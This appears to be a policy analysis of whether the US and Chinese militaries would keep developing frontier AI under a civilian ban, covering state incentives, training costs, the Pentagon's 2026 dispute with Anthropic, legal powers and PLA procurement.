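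A military exemption removes the expected penalty, so the trusting government compares 40 with 30 and continues. An exemption can therefore lead even a fairly trusting government to develop frontier AI when it would have obeyed a ban that had no exemption.

The rule leaves out how the rival reacts. If one government's secret programme leaks, even as a rumour, the other government's estimate of r rises, and it may start its own programme. The first government's suspicion would then have helped make itself true, as in the security dilemma.

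### What leaders appear to believe

According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. He also repeated his objection to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In terms of the rule, these remarks suggest a high G and a high L.

However, Trump also said in the speech that AI should be called "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The remark may therefore mean only that whoever leads in AI wins, which many politicians believe and which doesn't require anyone to build a system smarter than all humans.

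The same caution applies to the names of government bodies. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter, but a task force is not a training programme. The Pentagon then renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, but said that the mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

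The Pentagon's 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy is better evidence because it tells officials how to weigh one risk against another. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the strategy instructs them to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which is close to a direct statement that rL is larger than H. However, the strategy covers the use of AI throughout the department, and the Pentagon might judge the risks of training a superintelligence differently.

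Arms control talks also give some indication of what limits on military AI governments would accept. In Geneva in November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, and most wanted to. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument that may never be legally binding.

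Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts more of the blame on Russia but notes that the United States also wants more freedom to develop such weapons. The conference works by consensus, so no vote recorded each country's position. China accepted the final text, as every party had to, and these accounts don't accuse it of blocking a stronger one.

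China might not accept a ban on development. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. The two have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

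This record shows that both governments dislike formal limits on military AI. It is weaker evidence about frontier development, because the talks covered weapons and their military use. A drone that picks its own targets can run on a model too small to raise fears of an AI takeover. If fear of losing control turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a government could refuse a treaty on drones and still sign one on superintelligence. The nuclear statement is a small sign that shared fear of an accident can produce agreement where other arguments have failed.

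### Why the incentive may be weaker than it looks

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, doubts that there is an AI arms race. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition" between the United States and China, won by whichever armed force learns to use AI best. In most tactical revolutions, he argues, working out how to use a technology such as the tank or the aeroplane mattered more than having it first or having the best version.

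If that is right, G is small. Under a ban that leaves existing models legal, an army could spend years learning to use the ones it already has. A secret training run would divert money and skilled staff from that work.

The 1 per cent figure, however, reflects an arrangement in which private investors pay for frontier training and the Pentagon buys access to the results. A civilian ban would end that arrangement, and the Pentagon would have to pay for new models itself or do without them. Its current spending doesn't show which it would choose. The figure is also more than a year old.

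Commanders have their own reasons to be cautious about AI. Scharre says that senior American officers generally want humans to stay in control, partly because they know AI systems make mistakes. These systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war. For instance, there is no good data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so a system designed to predict one can't be properly tested. More compute would not provide the missing data. An officer who has to rely on a system in combat may reasonably prefer an older model with known faults to a new one that is more capable on average.

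Many military jobs don't need a frontier model. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, and software that recognises vehicles in satellite images can be fairly narrow. Cyber operations are the clearest exception. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there, because the work is done in software and nobody has to move fuel or ammunition. A more capable model could find weaknesses that an older one misses, and the side that finds them first can use them immediately. An intelligence agency therefore probably has a stronger motive than an army to train a new frontier model.

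A lower estimate of L would weaken the incentive further. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep them off computer networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race would still be very hard to conquer. But L depends on what leaders believe, and another contributor, writing on deterrence, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

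### Why armed forces might go ahead anyway

Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks armed forces have unusually strong reasons to adopt AI before they know how well it works. A hospital that buys a bad system can be sued, but when a weapons project fails, taxpayers bear the cost, and secrecy may keep them from finding out. Military planners also prepare for the worst case, so uncertainty about what a rival can do pushes them to move sooner, while a company might wait for more information.

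In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the Pentagon will fund several competing systems at once and accept that some will fail. This willingness to waste money would help a secret development programme, because it makes K matter less. However, the contracts are small compared with spending on frontier AI, and they paid for access to the companies' technology.

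Sullivan and Scharre disagree less than they seem to. Both mainly describe adoption, which Sullivan thinks is fast and Scharre thinks is slowed by conservative institutions. Neither shows that the Pentagon would train a frontier model if companies couldn't. But Sullivan's argument is a reason to expect that the armed forces would favor hedging against Chinese cheating if a president asked them.

Their advice would also reflect their own interests. Jervis observed that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake. An agency that runs a frontier programme gets the budget and the prestige, while the whole country faces the sanctions if inspectors find the programme. The trusting government in the example above would stop, but an agency within it that counted only a quarter of the expected penalty and harm would favour continuing. Its total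 against continuing would fall from 60 to 22.5, below the 40 in favour.

The Pentagon's strategy adds a budget incentive. Sullivan reports that exercises that fail to "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review. This rewards the use of existing models, but it also creates offices and careers that depend on continued improvements in the models.

Rivalry between the services could add to the pressure to keep developing AI. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force each developed an intermediate-range missile, Jupiter and Thor, for much the same job. If the Air Force won approval for a frontier model, the Navy would have a reason to ask for one too. Rivalry could also hold development back, because training a frontier model would compete with ships and aircraft for money. The officers who command those would resist, much as the cavalry was unenthusiastic about tanks.

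Secrecy makes all of these incentives harder to check. Sullivan says the Pentagon's strategy has classified annexes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon's AI office was renamed, experts urged the Pentagon to share more information about the office's work, as the old office used to.

The most serious distortion may be in r, the estimate of whether the rival is cheating. Leaders get that estimate largely from intelligence agencies. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as stockpiles in blood banks. Scharre says the KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent in, so they filed bogus reports. An agency that gains staff and money from signs of foreign cheating could make a similar mistake without anyone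 deliberately lying.

Planners can also leave mutual restraint out of their analysis. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

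### Would every state defect?

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project (IGP) argues that incentives like these would defeat any moratorium. IGP says the United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India are unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, and would not want foreign inspectors to see their most advanced software and hardware. Anthropic has offered to research the systems that a credible pause would require. IGP replies that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, not technical knowledge. It learned this when it promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks.

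That experience is a fair warning, but Mueller's prediction about incentives depends on leaders believing that defection would bring a large advantage. Mueller himself doesn't seem to believe it would. IGP calls the military and business advantages of leadership "alleged" and rejects the idea that self-improving software will produce an all-powerful system. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* treats AI as a general function of networked computers, present in some form since the 1950s. If leaders came to agree with him, G and L would both shrink, and leaders would have less reason to cheat but also less reason to want a moratorium.

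Katzke and Futerman would reply that Mueller has chosen the wrong game, and that states are in a stag hunt, where a state has no reason to defect unless it expects others to. This is a good answer to the claim that every state would always defect, but it doesn't show that states would trust each other enough to start cooperating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

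Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states that interact repeatedly can punish each other for breaking an agreement. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so nobody can then punish the winner. With the values used earlier and a shared harm of 1, their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each round without AGI is worth 2 to each country if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 to a country that accelerates alone. The threat of punishment then deters acceleration only if AGI has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving in any given round. An agreement can therefore hold if leaders think AGI is many rounds away, but leaders who expect it next year would break it.

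These replies make a treaty between the United States and China look more feasible than Mueller allows, provided that both fear losing control and can check on each other. They give much weaker support for a ban that only one country adopts. If Congress banned frontier AI and China had promised nothing, China could continue openly without breaking any agreement. In the example above, r would be close to 1, and the total in favour of continuing would be about 120 against 60. In the stag hunt, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a country's best choice is to keep racing if the other side does.

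## Whether the US military could build frontier AI without a civilian industry

If a president chose to keep developing frontier AI for the military, training it would still take chips, electricity, money, researchers, data and a lot of know-how. The US government has some of these and buys the rest, mostly from the companies whose frontier AI work a civilian ban would stop.

### What the government owns and what it buys

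The government's most powerful publicly known computers belong to the Energy Department. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD processors that can train AI models, though the laboratory bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, the mid-2025 threshold for a frontier model, in a little over two months. Companies had already passed that threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. El Capitan would need about 11 months to match that, during which it would be unavailable for weapons simulations.

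In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A machine of that size could repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months. The department planned it as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so it would still depend on suppliers.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies rent much of their computing. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, keeps its computing capacity secret. Its data centre in Utah reportedly has a power capacity of 65 megawatts. If the agency filled it with H100 chips, it could run roughly 45,000 of them, which would only add about as much computing as the El Capitan supercomputer has.

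The armed forces buy most of their electricity from civilian utilities, but the government has plenty of land to build on. In 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres that it wanted private companies to build and run.

The government employs many good scientists but few people who have trained a frontier model. Most civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers millions. The contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories have more freedom to set pay, but not nearly enough to match those companies.

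Data is the government's strongest input. It has satellite images, intercepted messages and decades of classified reports that no company can see. These would make a model more useful for intelligence work, but a general-purpose model learns mostly from public text and code, and from practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Some of the military's data is also held in a contractor's system. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the data analytics company Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and recommends targets, although taxpayers paid for its development.

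Know-how is hard to acquire without the people who have it. Companies have learned through many failed training runs how to keep 100,000 chips working together and what mix of data to use, and they publish little of this. Toh and Mullins say the government has been outsourcing technology since the late 1970s and has lost much of its own ability to produce weapons and maintain systems.

In a 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration told the Defense and Energy Departments to design and build government facilities that could use frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis, according to *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024). The memorandum also called for faster purchasing from companies, and the visible growth since then has been in purchasing.

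The Pentagon may not know much about how its suppliers work. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training. The proposal suggests that the Pentagon doesn't routinely get this information now.

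### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon found it hard to give up even one AI supplier. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

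The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would otherwise either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor Claude to the military's needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too risky to buy and too valuable to lose.

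Anthropic refused. PBS reported that President Trump then told most agencies to stop using its products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was embedded in military platforms. The formal designation in early March barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude. In court, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

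Many of the people who had to remove Claude didn't want to. Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that staff and contractors considered it better than the alternatives, and that some were stalling. Users told Capacity that replacing it could take up to 18 months, because they would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections to other software and retest the systems.

The move went faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved to other vendors and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reports that the Maven system had switched months earlier. Michael also admitted the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model".

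These figures come from an official with a strong incentive to say that the move went well. In October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they link to about its struggle to remove Claude are from March. The move probably took about seven months, but nobody outside the Pentagon has shown that the new models do the work as well as Claude did.

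Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations of the company under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation, finding unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once kept it from doing tasks that government users requested.

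On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon can force a company to supply a model, a question that would matter more after a ban. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Judges with that concern might also hesitate to stop a wartime training run.

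The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon relies on companies for its models, but weaker evidence about what it would do if the whole industry stopped. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had comparable models for sale, and buying one was far cheaper than training its own. After a ban on development, it could keep running the models it had, but no American company could offer it a newer one.

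### More suppliers and more users

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by signing up more companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing rather than frontier models.

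Having eight suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to insist on restrictions, but it doesn't protect the military against a law that stops them all at once.

The agreements also don't necessarily give the Pentagon the models' weights. Google's classified contract reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operations, but a Google spokesperson described the arrangement as API access to commercial models, according to Fudan University. An API lets a customer send requests to a model and get answers without holding its weights, so an agency with only API access couldn't train a successor from the model itself.

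On the unclassified side, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and more than 2 million in a single week by September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures may not be strictly comparable, since Constantin describes the June figure as daily users and other reports don't. Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*) reports about half a million "power users", which is a better indication of how many people rely on the platform heavily.

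Google's Gemini was the only major model on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal until 31 August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is for work such as planning, logistics and filling out travel forms. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT Mil's security.

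Even with these products, the military can lag behind an ordinary customer. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The Pentagon says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, so either access varies or some of those agents are very simple tools. If the military still has trouble deploying finished models, it is probably not close to training better ones.

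### What a frontier run would cost

The table gives the estimated cost of two training runs, one about twice the size of Grok 4's and one ten times the size of the first. The estimates assume Blackwell chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, with 2 kilowatts of power for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking. Renting a chip costs $3 an hour, and building a data centre costs $40 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic could cut these costs by half or more.

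| | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 130,000 | 1.3 million |
| Power | 260 megawatts | 2.6 gigawatts |
| Rent for the final run | $0.9 billion | $9 billion |
| Cost of building the data centre | $10 billion | $100 billion |

A cruder method gives a similar answer for the smaller run. Frazier put the cost of training Google's Gemini, released in late 2023, at more than $100 million, and estimated that the cost of leading runs grows perhaps 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would reach about $1.4 billion after three years.

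The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final runs of released models. A state project with less experience would need at least as many experiments, so the cost of the data centre is a better guide to its budget than the cost of renting compute for a single run.

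The Pentagon could afford the smaller data centre, which would cost $10 billion. That is slightly more than it spends on AI in a year, something like $9 billion if AI takes about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, as Paul Scharre says. It is also about 7 per cent of the Pentagon's yearly budget for research, development and testing, which is roughly $150 billion. The larger data centre would take two-thirds of that budget.

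In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $650 billion or so in capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. The four contracts that the Pentagon signed with AI companies in 2025 were worth at most $800 million altogether, less than the cost of renting the computing power for the smaller run.

But budgets can change quickly. Fudan University, citing Military Times, reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Congress doesn't have to agree, and the group doesn't train frontier models. But an administration that asks for $55 billion for autonomous systems could plausibly ask for a similar amount for a frontier model.

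### Whether a secret budget could hide it

Congress gave the intelligence agencies about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, and the government publishes almost nothing about how they spend it. A $1 billion training run would be easy to hide in a budget that size. In the mid-1990s, overseers discovered that the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds American spy satellites, had accumulated nearly $4 billion in unspent money.

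Hiding the smaller data centre would be harder but still possible. $10 billion spread over two years would add about 5 per cent to the intelligence budget, which the agencies could disguise by cutting something else. A few senior members of Congress would probably have to know.

The larger data centre, a $100 billion project, would be too big to hide in the intelligence budget. Spread over three years, it would increase that budget by almost a third, and the government has to publish the total. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from most of Congress, but it cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of American spending on the Second World War. The data centre would cost about a tenth of a year's defence budget, possibly in peacetime. It would also need 1.3 million chips from a handful of suppliers and as much power as a large city, which would be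 hard to conceal even if the spending were hidden.

### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

The cost of leading the field is rising, but the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million in chip rental, excluding experiments and staff. V3 performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year.

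Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $45 million in three years, even if chips didn't improve. Over the same three years, the cost of a leading run would rise from $1 billion to about $14 billion if it kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year.

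Cheaper copies of existing models do little to help an agency compete with companies that keep building better ones. Under a civilian ban, the best legal model would stay as capable as it was on the day the ban began, and an agency would only have to surpass it slightly to have the most capable model in the country. If the cost of doing so fell every year, even a modest secret budget might eventually be enough.

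Falling costs are probably the best argument that a military could continue, but that argument assumes that methods keep improving. Companies discovered many of the methods that lowered costs, and a ban would stop much of their research. An agency could use everything published before the ban, but would then have to find further improvements itself or take them from abroad.

### How the state could continue

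The easiest way for the military to continue would be a classified contract with a company that already trains frontier models. The company would already have the chips, code and staff, so the work could start within weeks or continue without a break. The main obstacle would be a ban that covers contractors. Even if the ban didn't cover them, the Pentagon would have to replace the investors' money, because it would be the only customer for a new model.

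A company could also refuse to cooperate. Anthropic refused over contract terms, but it said in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Other companies were ready to take its place. Toh and Mullins recount that Google left Project Maven in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and that Palantir soon took over the contract. Refusal would matter more for frontier training because few companies can train frontier models.

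The government could also use the Energy Department's laboratories, which it owns and contractors run. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with very large computers. They already have some contact with frontier models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratories could begin a run of 10²⁶ operations on El Capitan within months if the White House gave it priority over weapons work.

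To go much further, the laboratories would need more chips and more people who know how to train large models. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 chips in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, but a government project with federal procurement rules and classified construction would probably take more than a year to do the same. A ban that covers contractors would probably also cover the laboratories' scientists, who work for contractors rather than the civil service, unless Congress made an exception.

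The Defense Production Act of 1950 might let the President compel companies to help the military build frontier AI. It allows the government to make companies accept and prioritise national defence contracts, and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use these powers to take over the compute for frontier training, which would effectively ban frontier training outside its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

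The Pentagon could issue orders under the Defense Production Act within days, since it already issues hundreds of thousands of routine ones every year. Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Act to make Anthropic change its product. He designated the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court has ruled on whether the Act allows this kind of order. The Act doesn't provide the money for a training run, and it can't stop a company's engineers from resigning.

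A new ban that clearly covered contractors should take priority over the general powers in the Act. But the Act also protects companies from penalties for obeying its orders, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that the President ordered to train a banned model would rely on this protection. Congress could remove it for frontier training, but the people drafting the ban would need to anticipate the problem.

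The government could also take over chips that companies no longer needed. A ban on training would leave many chips idle, although companies would still use some to run existing models for their customers. Seizing the chips would require authority from Congress and compensation for the owners. Leasing them would be simpler and could take a few months, and companies with large debts and underused data centres would welcome the rent. The advantage would fade within several years as the chips aged, unless manufacturers kept making new ones.

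Weights are even easier to transfer, because a frontier model fits on a few hard drives, which a company could hand over in a day.

People would be the hardest to transfer. A security clearance can take many months and normally requires US citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo reported in 2024 that slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China than in the United States. Some researchers who are citizens would refuse to join. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the brief doesn't show how many would turn down a well-paid government job after a ban had eliminated their old one.

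Finally, the military could start training existing models further immediately, with a fairly small number of chips. It can download open-weight models, though many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, and the Pentagon may not want to build on those. For a closed American model, it would need the company to provide the weights or do the training.

Giving an existing model a small amount of further training still counts as military use. With more training it can become development, because companies now get large improvements by having a finished model practise on difficult tasks. xAI said that it used about as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as on the original training. A ban that counted only the original training would let an agency take a legal model and give it as much further training as a frontier company would. A limit on total compute would forbid this, but it would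 be very hard to enforce against smaller amounts of further training.

### Would a ban starve a state project or supply it?

Toh and Mullins describe a military that rents its AI and has lost much of its ability to build technology. If they are right, a ban without an exemption for contractors would severely hinder military development. Bostrom worries about a ban with an exemption, which could instead help military development because a state project would face no civilian competition for chips or staff.

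A ban would make chips cheaper and easier to get, but it wouldn't make funding easier to get. The Pentagon would have to ask Congress for $10 billion or more to build frontier AI just after Congress had outlawed civilian frontier AI as too dangerous. Officials could argue that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," as Graham reports the Pentagon's chief AI officer has already said in response to calls for a slowdown. That argument might persuade Congress if China were still training frontier models, but it would be much less likely to if China had stopped too.

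The outcome depends even more on who could lawfully use the idle chips. If the ban exempted contractors, the Pentagon could hire a whole AI company, including its staff, code and data centres, and continue development after a short interruption. Its project would probably be smaller than the industry it replaced, because no investors would share the cost, but one project might be enough to train a frontier model. Bostrom's worry therefore seems right if contractors are exempt.

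If the ban covered contractors and Congress removed the protection in the Defense Production Act, the government would have to hire researchers into the civil service, at a fraction of their old pay, and have them build a training programme without help from any company. It could probably do this eventually, since it has the land and could find the money, and civilian models would be easier to surpass once they stopped improving. But it would likely take several years, during which the Pentagon would have the models it already used and any improvements it could get by training them further.

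The government could shorten the delay by preparing before the ban took effect. If Congress gave companies a year's notice, the Pentagon could spend the year buying chips, copying weights and getting clearances for researchers willing to move.

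## What the Chinese state and army would do under a ban

An American ban on frontier AI would leave Chinese companies free to keep training models, and the PLA could keep buying from them. The main uncertainty in that case is how fast Chinese AI would improve without American models to learn from. A Chinese ban would stop those companies, and the PLA would have to stop too, get permission to continue, or disobey. The main uncertainty would then be whether the Communist Party's leaders wanted the PLA to stop, since hardly anyone else could force it to.

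### How the PLA gets its AI

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to connect the arms industry with the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced a broader policy, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping has used it to bring civilian technology and more competition into defence. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Beijing now uses the term less in public but has kept the same goals.

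Their study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best public evidence of who sells AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, had language models extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They define "AI-related" broadly, including drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

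In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, which together won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies won bigger contracts, worth about $750,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the other companies. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any company. Some of the apparently private firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, so the study is better evidence that the PLA has many suppliers than that those suppliers are independent.

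Civilian universities sell to the PLA too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to a press report carried by Magzter. The work included helping the military track fast-moving targets and generate designs for underwater drones.

None of this looks like frontier development. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, less than the roughly $0.9 billion it would cost to rent the chips for one training run of 10²⁷ operations. But the study left out classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can get access to contracts the PLA doesn't advertise.

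For a second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read a large subset of more than 9,000 public PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, find submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. It especially wanted systems to help commanders make decisions, partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. Most budgets were small, and many projects had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

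Some requests were for suppliers to deploy models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. The PLA may be able to get such models without a supplier. Zhou (2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that anyone who follows the licence can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and run them on their own servers. American open-weight models have also been useful to the PLA. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot by tuning Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

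All of this is military use of existing models, or development of small, specialised ones. It shows that the PLA is ambitious about AI, but not that it wants to train a frontier model itself. The PLA has little reason to do so as long as Chinese companies publish models nearly as good as the American ones.

### Chips, smuggling and distillation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has changed the limits several times. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip older than its Blackwell line, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

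Chinese factories have struggled to fill the gap. In June 2025 an American export control official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. A training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 370,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, compared with 130,000 Blackwells. That is nearly two years of output at the 2025 rate, though Huawei has probably expanded since then. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 37,000. China could therefore fairly easily equip a PLA project that stayed some way behind the frontier, but one at the frontier would take chips from companies that also want them.

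Smuggling adds to China's supply of advanced chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s in one data centre, they could match the Grok 4 training run in a little over 100 days, but in practice the chips went to many different buyers.

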